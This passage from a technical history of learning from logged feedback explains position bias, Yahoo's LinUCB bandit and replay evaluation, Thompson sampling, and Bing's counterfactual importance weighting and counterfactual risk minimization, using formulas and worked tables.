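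A search company could have measured this by launching the same ads in several separate markets, like the eight worlds of the music experiment, or by randomly moving long-standing top ads down the page and comparing their clicks with those of competing ads. Microsoft's researchers had altered live rankings by 2008, so the second method was available. Companies may have kept such results private, or nobody may have run the tests.

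An ad's undeserved lead may also be short-lived, because bids change, models learn from related ads too, and campaigns can be short. Richardson and colleagues wrote that many advertisers started new campaigns every month and some every day.

*Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (2015) provides later, suggestive evidence. It reports that a suitable exploration policy could raise a production system's click rate even during exploration. If randomly varying the order brings more clicks, the existing order was not the best one, as in C1. However, the comparison used logged data, and an order can be poor for reasons other than a feedback loop.

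*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) draws on live experiments at the games company Roblox to argue that such experiments often favour the current model over a new one, because both learn from data that the current model shaped. This comes closer to measuring an incumbent's advantage, but it concerns whole recommendation models, not individual ads.

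### Correcting for position in 2025 and 2026

Google's engineers were still working on the position effect in 2022, when *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) described splitting their ad model into factors so that it would cope better with changes in an ad's position and format. Later theoretical work has addressed the problem in Bottou's example. Hager and colleagues showed that past rankings do not bias a two-tower model that describes users perfectly, but can amplify the errors of an imperfect one if those errors are related to the items' positions. They proposed reweighting the data to reduce this effect. Results on live traffic depend on the method. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) describes a test in which hiding the position from the model in 15 per cent of training examples brought no significant gain, while a model with a separate position correction did significantly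 better than the existing system. The latter model's earlier scores on logged data had been mixed, which is less surprising given that logged clicks also contain position bias. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) similarly warns that tuning on raw clicks can select a worse ranker. Random swaps are still used to measure the curve, and the ad-ranking method in *CaliCausalRank* (2026) calls for shuffling 1 per cent of impressions, though its experiments only simulated the position effect. According to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), most corrections still handle only one kind of bias and have trouble separating position from other influences, such as users' trust in the search engine.

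## Random exploration in Yahoo's news recommender

Position matters less when a system tests all its options in the same place. In 2009, Yahoo's front page had a panel called the Today Module, which listed four news articles and highlighted one with a large picture and a summary. Editors kept a pool of about 20 articles and refreshed it every hour, and software chose which article to highlight. Yahoo's researchers counted only clicks on the highlighted article, so they didn't need a click curve to correct for position.

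They were still missing data, since a visit provided none on the other 19 articles. The pool also kept changing, so an article that happened to get few clicks at first could leave it before being shown again.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated choosing which article to highlight as a contextual bandit problem. The visitor and the available articles are the context, the highlighted article is the action and a click is the reward. Most recommendation research at the time tried to predict ratings in a fixed dataset, as Lihong Li recalled when the International World Wide Web Conference Committee (2023) gave the paper its Test of Time award. Li named Amazon, Netflix and the New York Times among the later users of contextual bandits and their variants. Many recommenders still don't use them. *A Practical Algorithm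 for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) points out that several common neural designs include no exploration and may therefore get stuck with a suboptimal policy.

### An estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues called their algorithm LinUCB. "Lin" is for linear, and "UCB" is for upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest click probability that the data still make plausible. The algorithm describes each visitor by six numbers, written as a vector $x$. Five of them measure how closely the visitor resembles five groups of readers, and the sixth is always 1. For each visit, LinUCB does the following:

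1. For each article $a$, it collects the earlier visitors who saw that article and computes $A_a = I + \sum x_i x_i^{\top}$ and $b_a = \sum r_i x_i$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $r_i$ is 1 if visitor $i$ clicked and 0 otherwise.
2. It estimates the article's weights as $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$, a standard method called ridge regression.
3. It gives the article a score for the current visitor:

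$$\text{score}_a = \hat\theta_a^{\top}x + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

4. It shows the article with the highest score, records whether the visitor clicks, and updates $A_a$ and $b_a$ for that article only.

The first term of the score is the estimated click probability. The second is the bonus, which shrinks as more visitors of the same kind see the article. Engineers scale the bonus by setting $\alpha$.

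If the algorithm has no information about visitors, $x$ is the number 1. The estimate is then the number of clicks divided by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of showings, and the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and an established article has 500 clicks from 9,999 showings. Its score is 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.06. A newer article with 3 clicks from 99 showings scores 0.03 + 0.10, or 0.13, so the site shows the newer one. If its click rate stays at 3 per cent, its score falls below 0.06 once it has had about 1,100 showings, and the established article returns. The site gets about 20 fewer clicks during this test than it would have from the established article. If the newer article's true rate is 7 per cent, the site will normally keep showing it.

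The bonus would also bring ad D from the auction example back onto the page. D disappeared after getting one click in 100 showings. Its bonus would be about 0.10, ten times its estimated click rate.

Because Li and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed, an article that gets few clicks by chance can still fall below the leader's score and stay there, especially if $\alpha$ is small. Other versions of UCB raise the bonus slowly over time, so every option eventually gets another trial.

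### Where the 12.5 per cent came from

On a randomly chosen share of visits in May 2009, Yahoo highlighted an article picked at random from the pool. Li and colleagues used one day of this traffic to tune their algorithms and a week of it, about 36 million visits, to compare them. The baseline was ε-greedy, which shows a random article on a fixed fraction of visits and otherwise shows the article with the highest estimated click rate.

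The paper assumes that a site splits its traffic in two. The algorithm explores on one part, while the site shows the rest of its visitors whichever article currently has the highest estimated click rate. The paper's table gives click rates as multiples of the rate achieved by choosing articles at random.

| Algorithm | While exploring | Using the estimates | Using estimates from 1% of the data |
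|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, not personalised | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| UCB, not personalised | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| ε-greedy, personalised | 1.31 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB with shared features | 1.66 | 1.73 | 1.48 |

LinUCB's well-known gain of 12.5 per cent is the rise from 1.60 to 1.80. Most of it came from personalisation, since ε-greedy with the same information about visitors gained 10.8 per cent. The uncertainty bonus mattered more while the algorithms were exploring, when LinUCB got 26 per cent more clicks than personalised ε-greedy. The bonus greatly reduced the number of clicks lost to exploration but only slightly improved the resulting choices.

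The version with shared features did best when data were scarce. It adds 36 inputs that combine groups of readers with groups of articles, so a click on one article also changes the estimates for similar ones.

### Scoring a new policy on old random traffic

Li and colleagues calculated LinUCB's click rates in this comparison from the log of random traffic, without showing its picks to live visitors. They examined the method, which they call replay, more fully in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), a paper presented in 2011. Replay goes through the log one visit at a time, and the new algorithm picks an article for each. If the pick matches the article that the visitor saw, the visit counts towards the score and the algorithm learns from it. Otherwise, replay skips the visit.

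In the following example, a site has one article about sport and one about politics, and it tosses a coin to choose which to show each visitor. The new policy would show sport to visitors under 40 and politics to everyone else. The third column gives what each visitor would do under the new policy. The log contains this information only for the visits that replay keeps.

| Visitor | New policy's choice | Would click on it? | Article in the log | Replay |
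|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sport | Yes | Sport | Keeps, click |
| 2 | Politics | No | Sport | Skips |
| 3 | Politics | Yes | Politics | Keeps, click |
| 4 | Sport | No | Sport | Keeps, no click |
| 5 | Sport | No | Politics | Skips |
| 6 | Politics | Yes | Sport | Skips |
| 7 | Sport | No | Politics | Skips |
| 8 | Politics | No | Politics | Keeps, no click |
| 9 | Sport | Yes | Politics | Skips |
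| 10 | Politics | No | Sport | Skips |

Replay keeps four visits, two of which led to clicks, so it estimates a click rate of 50 per cent. The true rate for these ten people is 40 per cent. An error of this size is normal in such a small sample, and the estimate could equally have been too low, because the coin tosses did not depend on who the visitors were or what they liked. Averaged over every possible run of ten tosses, except the one that leaves no visits to keep, the estimate is exactly 40 per cent.

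This guarantee does not hold when the logged choices were not random. Suppose the site had chosen articles by guessing its visitors' tastes, and its choices had matched the new policy's only for visitors 1, 3, 6 and 9. Replay would have kept only those four visits and produced an estimate of 100 per cent.

The drawback of replay is that it discards data. With $K$ articles, it keeps an average of one visit in $K$, so it skips half the log when there are two articles and would keep about 1.8 million of the 36 million visits with Yahoo's pool of 20.

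Even an unbiased estimate can be far off if an algorithm's results depend heavily on early chance. Li and colleagues imagine an algorithm choosing between two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody does. It picks one at random on the first visit, with even odds, and shows that article from then on. Its expected click rate is 50 per cent, but any single replay run gives either 0 or 100 per cent, however long the log. Only repeated runs would show the average, and the music experiment needed several separate worlds for the same reason.

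Li and colleagues also checked replay against live traffic. For a policy that showed everyone the article with the highest estimated click rate, the replay and live click rates were very close on each of ten days in November 2009. To make the rates comparable, the researchers had to count repeated views of an article by the same person as one view. Live visitors saw the leading article repeatedly, which probably made them less likely to click, while visitors in the random traffic usually saw something different.

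The check was harder for algorithms that kept learning, because Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the page without logging this. Li and colleagues therefore divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live one and compared the algorithms' ratios day by day. The fitted slope was 1.02 for two simple algorithms and 1.11 for a simple algorithm and a personalised one. If the second slope means that replay favoured one algorithm by about 11 per cent, that advantage is nearly as large as LinUCB's whole gain. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the models' relative performance carried over to live traffic.

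### Logs without deliberate randomisation

A company that has never randomised can't use replay on its old logs. Strehl and colleagues proposed using changes in the system over time as a substitute. If an engine showed one ad on Monday and another on Tuesday, to equal numbers of similar users, then over the two days each ad had a 50 per cent chance of appearing. Their estimate of a new policy's value is

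$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{r \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{new policy picks } a]}{\max(\hat\pi(a \mid x),\, \tau)}$$

where $\hat\pi(a \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that the old system would show ad $a$ in context $x$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without the floor $\tau$, a click on an ad with a probability of one in 10,000 would count 10,000 times, and a tiny error in that probability could ruin the result. With $\tau$ at 0.05, no click counts more than 20 times.

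The floor makes the method's estimates conservative. An ad whose true probability of being shown is 0.01 gets, on average, a fifth of the value it deserves. If the estimated probabilities are right, the method never overestimates a policy on average, so a few lucky clicks are less likely to mislead a company. The method makes better use of the data collected under a direct feedback loop, but it gives a value of zero to any ad that the old system never showed, because the loop prevented the system from collecting data on that ad.

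Strehl and colleagues tested it on an ad log with 880,000 ads and 35 million training events. Their policy chose only among ads that had already appeared on the page. With $\tau$ at 0.05, its estimated click rate was 1.32 per cent, compared with 1.11 per cent for random choice among the same ads. An ordinary supervised model, free to choose any ad, scored zero on a smaller test, and the researchers found its choices implausible when they looked at them. The old system's actual click rate was higher, at 2.13 per cent, but the figures for the new policies are deliberately low estimates.

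Changes in a system over time are also a poor substitute for randomization if the world changes too. In an example from Strehl and colleagues, an ad runs out of budget after the first day and a second ad replaces it. The second ad's estimated probability of being shown is one half, although it was certain to appear on day two. An evaluation on day two therefore doubles the old system's value. A policy of always showing the first ad gets an estimated value of zero, even if that ad is better.

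Their proof also assumes that the old system's choices did not depend on earlier events in the log, an assumption that fails for any system in a feedback loop. In a test on Yahoo's news data, they used LinUCB as the old system, and the estimates were still reasonably accurate for a wide range of $\tau$.

### Thompson sampling and the cost of never exploring

*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) revived a method from 1933. The method randomly draws a click rate for each option and shows the option with the highest draw, as in the earlier example from Microsoft's slides. For an option with $S$ clicks and $F$ non-clicks, the rate is commonly drawn from the Beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $F+1$. The newer article in the earlier example, with 3 clicks from 99 showings, would then appear on about a quarter of visits, while UCB would show it to everyone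 until new data arrived.

This difference matters because click data usually arrive in batches. In a simulation with ten items and a million visits, Chapelle and Li measured regret, the number of clicks lost compared with always showing the best item. UCB lost about 24,000 clicks and Thompson sampling 9,000 when the algorithms were updated after every visit. Updating them only after every 1,000 visits raised the losses to about 226,000 and 59,000. On Yahoo's news log, Thompson sampling also did significantly better than the other methods when updates came an hour late.

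Chapelle and Li ran an ad experiment using real pages and ads with simulated clicks. It gives a rare estimate of how much a system loses if it never explores.

| Method, at its best setting | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.7% |
| LinUCB | 4.1% |
| ε-greedy | 5.0% |
| No exploration | 5.0% |
| Random choice | 32.0% |

Never exploring did little harm here, and random exploration brought almost no benefit. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of users and pages caused some exploration by itself. The result is evidence that not every system that selects its own data does badly. However, the simulated clicks followed the same type of formula as the learning model, which ruled out the kind of structural error that kept the worse item on top in Bottou's example.

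### When the log is wrong

All these methods need a correct record of what the system chose and how likely that choice was. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe how often such records go wrong in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. "Technical debt" means the later maintenance work that results from building software quickly. Their team at Microsoft built a general service for contextual bandits. MSN adopted it for its home page in early 2016, after a two-week test in which it raised clicks on one part of the page by more than 25 per cent compared with the editors' order.

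Random exploration is appealing partly because one randomised log can be used for many tests. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that evaluating a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests, in which a company runs two versions on live traffic. They grouped the failures they had met in practice into four types: biased feedback, incorrect data collection, changes in the environment, and weak monitoring. They noted that companies seldom publish such failures.

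To measure the damage, they introduced errors into MSN's data, trained a policy on it, and compared the policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on test data. With correct data, the two agreed to within 5 per cent.

| Error | How they simulated it | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs reveal which article the system chose | Added an input that marks the chosen article | 8.7 times |
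| Editors override a choice, but the log keeps its probability | Overrode 10% of choices | 3.0 times |
| An input is missing when the system decides | Removed visitors' demographic data | 2.4 times |
| Clicks on some articles arrive sooner | Moved clicks on the top two articles forward | 1.3 times |
| A visitor's history changes before training | Replaced 20% of histories with default values | 1.2 times |

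The overrides happened at MSN because editors sometimes locked breaking news in place. If the algorithm had picked another article with a probability of 0.02, the log would show that probability for the breaking story, although the story was certain to appear. Importance weighting, which here divides each reward by the logged probability, would then count every click on the story 50 times instead of once. Bottou also warned engineers about logging outcomes instead of decisions. The Microsoft service avoids the error by recording each choice and its probability when it makes the choice.

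People click on some articles, such as clickbait, faster than on others, so a model that trains on clicks as they arrive will temporarily favour those articles. At MSN, the service waited ten minutes after every decision before passing the result on for training.

Exploration also has to continue, because the news changes. A policy trained on one day's MSN data achieved 73 per cent of a freshly trained policy's click rate the next day and 46 per cent the day after. MSN's algorithm made a third of its decisions at random.

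### Choosing among very many options

Yahoo's and MSN's editors gave the algorithms at most a few dozen articles to choose from. Ad systems and large recommenders have far more options, which is why Google's engineers doubted that bandit methods would scale. As the number of options grows, replay becomes impractical first. Chapelle and Li's ad pages had 1,364 eligible ads on average. With that many on every page, replay would keep only about ten of the 13,000 page views they simulated per hour, so they used simulated clicks instead.

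The main solution has been to let options share information, as LinUCB does through shared features. *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm whose data needs, running time and memory do not depend on the number of options. It requires rewards to have a linear structure, so that trying one option provides information about others. Lists of items create even more combinations. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) cites SlateQ, which splits the long-term value of a list into values for single items, under assumptions about how users choose.

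Engineers can also correct for how often the old system showed each item when they train on its logs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst item most often and the best least often. A learner that ignored this imbalance settled mostly on the middle items. By the survey's formula, it would average 5.5 points, no better than choosing at random. A learner with the correction found the item worth 10. With many options, the correction becomes noisy. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) called designing more stable versions an open problem, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) still treats reliable learning from such logs as a fundamental question.

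A simpler solution is to give the bandit fewer options. The shopping site in *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) uses a bandit to select and order seven blocks of recommendations on a page, not to search the whole catalogue. The bandit then explores only the options on the short list. If the software that makes the list also learns from clicks, an item it leaves out gets no new data and has the same problem as ad D, but at an earlier stage. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains this kind of software entirely from past sessions, with weights based on an estimate of what the old system would have shown. These weights can correct for items the old system showed too rarely, but not for items it never showed.

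## Counterfactual estimation in Bing's ad placement

Yahoo lost some clicks by highlighting random articles, but filling a search page with random ads would also cost money and might annoy users. At Microsoft, Bottou and colleagues let Bing's auction choose the ads and randomised some of the numbers that went into it. They used the resulting log to estimate how the system would have performed with other settings. Such an estimate is called counterfactual because it describes conditions that did not occur.

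### Three loops around one auction

The click model's scores help determine which ads appear, and those ads affect the system through the three feedback loops in Bottou's slides. Users who see too many irrelevant ads switch to another search engine or learn to ignore ads. Advertisers adjust their bids based on what they earn from their clicks. The click model trains on the clicks that the chosen ads receive.

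The standard way to find out whether a change would help is an A/B test, but Bottou and colleagues list several drawbacks. The test needs a full implementation of the change, typically takes a couple of months, and competes with other tests for traffic. Advertisers are also harder to split into groups than users, because each auction involves several advertisers. Engineers can't run an A/B test for every idea, so they are tempted to look for answers in the logs they already have.

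### Why ordinary logs mislead

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the click estimate for the second mainline ad should account for the ad above it. Bottou and colleagues sampled pages from three hours of Bing's logs, 2,000 where the top ad's estimated click probability was below 0.15 and 2,000 where it was higher. The table gives the second ad's click rate in each group.

| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
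|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 0.15 or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad had a higher click-through rate when the top ad was strong. When the pages were split into two groups by the second ad's own estimate, its rate was lower under a strong top ad in both groups, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The likely explanation is that people who intend to buy something click more on ads in every position, and their searches also produce high estimates for both ads. The second ad had a high estimate on 25 per cent of the pages with a strong top ad, but on only 9 per cent of the others.

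Splitting the pages removes the influence of intention only to the extent that the second ad's estimate captures it, and other hidden causes could reverse the result again. Also, none of the three gaps between the rows is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the table illustrates a danger but is not good evidence about Bing's users.

Even if the engineer could reliably determine whether strong top ads take clicks from the ads below them, the right course of action would still be unclear. If they do, a model that accounts for this effect will predict clicks more accurately. It will also lower its estimates for second ads on commercial searches, and some of those ads will fall below the reserve and drop to the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expected that Bing would probably lose clicks and money as a result.

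The slides give a simpler example of a system creating a false pattern. A program highlights some of its suggestions in red, and a bug makes it do so more often for users who usually accept suggestions. Users accept 15 per cent of the red suggestions and 12 per cent of the plain ones, even though habitual acceptors and other users both accept plain suggestions slightly more often than red ones. If the program chose the colour at random, both groups would see red equally often, and the pattern would disappear.

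### One page view as a causal graph

Bottou and colleagues wrote down the causes of each event in a single page view to work out what to randomise in Bing and how to interpret the results.

| Variable | Direct causes | Do Bing's engineers know the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Query, $x$ | User's intent, $u$ | No |
| Eligible ads, $a$ | Query, stock of ads $v$ | Yes |
| Bids, $b$ | Query, stock of ads | Yes |
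| Scores, $q$ (click estimates and reserves) | Query, eligible ads | Yes |
| Ads on the page, $s$ | Eligible ads, scores, bids | Yes |
| Prices per click, $c$ | Eligible ads, scores, bids | Yes |
| Clicks, $y$ | Ads on the page, user's intent | No |
| Revenue, $z$ | Clicks, prices | Yes |

A causal graph is a drawing of such a table, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The engineers wrote most of the rules themselves, but they don't know how people decide what to search for and click on.

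The graph has no direct arrow from scores to clicks because users never see the scores. A new scoring model can therefore affect clicks only by changing which ads appear.

If $\omega$ stands for all the variables of one page view, the graph splits their joint probability into one factor for each row and one for the outside causes $u$ and $v$:

$$P(\omega) = P(u,v) \times \prod_{\text{rows}} P(\text{variable} \mid \text{its direct causes})$$

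A new scoring model changes only one factor of $P(\omega)$, the score distribution $P(q|x,a)$, and the result is a new joint probability, $P^*(\omega)$. This holds only if one page view does not affect the next, which Bottou and colleagues call the isolation assumption.

### Weighting what the log contains

The aim is to estimate $Y^*$, the average number of clicks per page under the new scores, from pages that Bing served under the old ones. Multiplying and dividing by $P(\omega)$ gives

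$$Y^* = \sum_\omega P^*(\omega)\,y = \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,w\,y, \qquad w = \frac{P^*(\omega)}{P(\omega)}$$

The second sum is the long-run average of $w$ times $y$ on pages served under the old model, so the average over the $n$ logged pages estimates $Y^*$. The weight $w$ is the probability that the new model would produce a page's scores, divided by the probability that the old one would. All the other factors appear in both $P^*(\omega)$ and $P(\omega)$ and cancel, including the unknown factor for how users click. The method, called importance weighting, therefore needs no model of the user.

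Bottou's lecture shows the calculation for a system that picks one of four actions at random, with unequal probabilities. The old system picks action 3 with probability 47 per cent and the new one would pick it with probability 35 per cent, so a reward that followed action 3 gets a weight of 35/47. The click numbers in the table are invented.

| Action | Old system | New system | Weight | Clicks in 1,000 views | Weighted clicks |
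|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 0.48 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 47% | 35% | 0.74 | 47 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 18% | 50% | 2.78 | 9 | 25.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 86 | 72.6 |

The old system's click rate is 8.6 per cent, and the estimate for the new one is about 7.3 per cent. The new system would do worse because it would choose action 4 half the time, and users click on that only 5 per cent of the time. (Yahoo's replay method is in essence a special case, in which every logged visit has either a weight of zero or the same fixed weight.)

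The formula fails if the new system would make a choice that the old one had no chance of making, because the weight's denominator, the old system's probability of making that choice, would be zero. An auction that always picks the highest scores gives most choices a probability of zero, so Bing had to add randomness.

### Too little exploration or too little data

A few lucky clicks can also dominate the estimate if they followed choices that the old system rarely made, because those clicks get very large weights. Strehl and colleagues had capped such weights, which keeps those pages in the estimate. Bottou and colleagues instead used what they call clipped weights, giving a weight of zero to every page whose weight would reach a limit $R$.

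Clipping makes the estimate too low, but the size of the error has a limit. Without clipping, the weights average 1 over a large log. The shortfall after clipping is therefore the share of the new system's behaviour that the log barely covers. If a page can bring at most $M$ clicks, then

$$\bar{Y}^* \;\le\; Y^* \;\le\; \bar{Y}^* + M\,(1-\bar{W}^*)$$

where $\bar{Y}^*$ is the expected result with clipped weights and $\bar{W}^*$ is the average clipped weight.

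In the four-action example, a limit of 2 removes action 4. The weighted clicks fall to 47.6 per 1,000 views and the average weight falls to 0.5. With at most one click per view, the new system's true click rate could be anywhere from 4.8 to 54.8 per cent. Bottou and colleagues call this range the inner interval. It is wide because the log has almost no usable data on half of what the new system would do. Collecting more data in the same way would not narrow it while the limit stays at 2, so the engineers would have to show action 4 more often.

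The clipped estimate also has an ordinary sampling error, described by the outer interval. In the example, this error is about 1.1 percentage points either way with 1,000 views and 0.1 with 100,000. A wide outer interval means that the log is too short, and the engineers can narrow the interval just by running the experiment longer.

A standard error alone would not reveal a lack of exploration, which is the usual weakness of logs from a direct feedback loop. Bottou and colleagues usually set $R$ to the fifth-largest weight. They got consistent results, though they admitted that the theory requires choosing $R$ before seeing the data.

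### Random reserves on 22 million pages

For the main experiment, the researchers randomised the mainline reserves. On each page, Bing multiplied all of them by

$$m = \rho\,e^{-\sigma^2/2+\sigma\varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier then has a log-normal distribution with mean $\rho$. With $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, reserves stayed the same on average, and about 95 per cent of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks, this produced a log of 22 million result pages.

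Estimating the effect of cutting all reserves by 18 per cent means weighting each page by the density of its multiplier with $\rho = 0.82$ divided by the density with $\rho = 1$. A page with a multiplier of 0.7 then counts as 1.6 pages, and a page with a multiplier of 1.2 counts as about half a page.

Bottou and colleagues estimated mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page for a range of cuts and increases to the reserves. They checked the estimates against a second group of pages, equal in size and from the same weeks, that ran with reserves about 18 per cent lower. The measured results matched the estimates closely. Revenue estimates were the least precise because a few very competitive queries command high prices.

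The match is good evidence that the method works for moderate changes. It doesn't test larger ones, because an 18 per cent cut lies well inside the range that the random multipliers covered. A common rule of thumb estimates how many unweighted pages would be equally informative by dividing the number of pages by the average squared weight. This gives about 14 million pages for an 18 per cent cut, about 100,000 for a 50 per cent cut, and less than one for a 75 per cent cut. The published inner intervals accordingly widen sharply outside the explored range.

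Randomising did little harm. The randomised pages had slightly more mainline ads than those of an unmodified control group. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not.

Bottou and colleagues could also use the same log to estimate the effect of changing the reserves by a different factor for each query, and the effect of more or less randomness, which helped them plan later experiments.

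### Weighting by what the user saw

Weighting each page by its exact multiplier wastes information, since many multipliers produce the same page. In the auction from the beginning of this history, ads A, B and C had scores of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.10, and the mainline reserve was 0.15. B stays in the mainline until the reserve rises by a third, and C joins it only if the reserve falls by a third, so any smaller change produces the same page.

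| Ads in the mainline | Multiplier | Probability with current reserves | Probability with reserves 18% lower | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Up to 0.67 | 11.5% | 29.5% | 2.57 |
| A and B | 0.67 to 1.33 | 75.2% | 66.7% | 0.89 |
| A | 1.33 to 1.60 | 9.1% | 3.0% | 0.33 |
| None | Above 1.60 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.20 |

Pages with only A and B in the mainline now all get a weight of 0.89, whereas under the original method their weights would range from 0.39 to 1.78, depending on a number that the user never saw. The weights vary less, so fewer need clipping. When Bottou and colleagues reanalysed their log this way, the inner intervals became much narrower, and the same data supported estimates for a much wider range of reserves.

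Weighting by the ads on the page works for clicks because the reserves affect clicks only through those ads. It does not work directly for revenue, which also depends on prices and therefore on the scores. For revenue, the weights were based on both the ads on the page and the prices of the ads that users clicked.

A predictor can narrow the outer interval. In a method called doubly robust estimation, engineers run a click model on the logged queries under the new settings, average its predictions, and use importance weighting only to correct its errors. The correction offsets the model's errors on average, and it takes less data to estimate when the model is accurate. Even a crude predictor can help engineers compare two versions of a system. Bing's click rates vary far more over the day than between two versions of its ad engine, and a predictor based only on the hour can remove much of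 this noise.

### Tuning the auction

Having estimated the effect of single changes, Bottou and colleagues used the same method to search for good settings. They tuned two numbers for each group of similar queries, the reserve multiplier and a "squashing exponent" $\alpha$. Leaving position aside, the exponent changes an ad's score from its bid times its click estimate to

$$\text{score} = \text{bid} \times (\text{click estimate})^{\alpha}$$

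An exponent below 1 reduces the influence of click estimates, which may be wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ad B from the example overtakes A, and ad D, whose click estimate was five times too low, moves ahead of C. All the scores also increase, so the reserves have to change at the same time.

For four weeks, Bing drew both numbers at random on part of its traffic and logged 12 million pages. The researchers then looked for the settings with the highest estimated value of clicks to advertisers, subject to a limit on the average number of mainline ads. They chose advertiser value over Bing's revenue because Bing could raise revenue just by charging more. They set the limit to protect users. With both choices, they were trying to avoid harm through the user and advertiser loops, which the experiment could not measure.

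An engineer could also have rerun old auctions with new settings and used the click model to simulate the clicks. But the exponent is meant to compensate for errors in that model, and a simulation based on the same model might hide them. Importance weighting uses real users' clicks instead.

Bottou and colleagues plotted the estimated value for one example group of queries, and it ranged only from 164 to 169 in arbitrary units. The gain from tuning this group was therefore probably a few per cent at most. They did not report a live test of the settings they found.

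Searching many settings for the best estimate can select one that the log barely covers and that looks good by luck. Bottou and colleagues recommended maximising the clipped estimate, which is close to a lower bound on performance. LinUCB at Yahoo instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, because it can try an uncertain article on the next visit and learn from the result. Bing's engineers were choosing a setting to keep after data collection had ended, so for them uncertainty was only a risk. The upper bound was still useful for planning the next experiment, since it showed which settings deserved more exploration.

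### Learning a whole policy from a log

Bing's researchers tuned a few numbers, but the same estimates can train a model with thousands of weights. The slides list early uses of such methods at LinkedIn, for placing ads, and in Bing's spelling corrector. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims at Cornell University developed a general approach in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) credits them with the name. They took the counterfactual view of the problem from Bottou and colleagues, whom they cite for it in the abstract of their journal version, *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015).

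They showed that it is unsafe to choose a policy by its weighted estimate alone. Suppose the log records losses, with 0 for a perfect result and positive numbers for bad ones. A policy that avoids every choice in the log gets a weight of zero on every row, so its estimated loss is zero, the best possible score. To prevent this, they rescaled losses to run from −1 for the best result to 0 for the worst, which gives such a policy the worst score instead.

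A further difficulty is that some policies are much harder to evaluate than others. A policy close to the old system has weights near 1 and a reliable estimate, while a very different one may owe its good estimate to a few heavily weighted rows. Swaminathan and Joachims add a penalty for this:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \left\{ \hat R(h) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{n}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the average weighted loss of policy $h$, with large weights capped, $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the variance of the weighted losses across the log, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the recommendation for Bing, this objective favours the policy with the best conservative performance guarantee.

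Their algorithm, POEM, trains a policy on this formula. They tested it on four datasets in which each item has several correct labels. A weak model sampled labels for each item from its own probabilities, and the only feedback the learner received was the number of wrong labels. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per item on new data, for versions that used the same optimiser.

| Dataset | Weak model that made the log | Weighting without the penalty | POEM | Supervised model with all correct labels |
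|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Yeast | 5.55 | 4.64 | 4.48 | 2.82 |
| TMC | 3.45 | 2.81 | 2.20 | 1.19 |
| LYRL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

POEM was significantly better than plain weighting on every dataset, but most of its improvement over the weak model came from the weighting. The penalty made a large difference only on TMC, where it removed 22 per cent of the errors. The last column shows how much worse a learner does when it has results only for the choices somebody else made.

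Swaminathan and Joachims also made the logging model less and less random. POEM kept improving on the model as long as some randomness remained, but once the model was almost deterministic, POEM could only match the model's most likely choices.

A follow-up paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), reported a severe problem with the usual estimator and proposed a self-normalised replacement. It divides the weighted average by the average weight, so a policy can't get a better score just because its average weight differs from 1.

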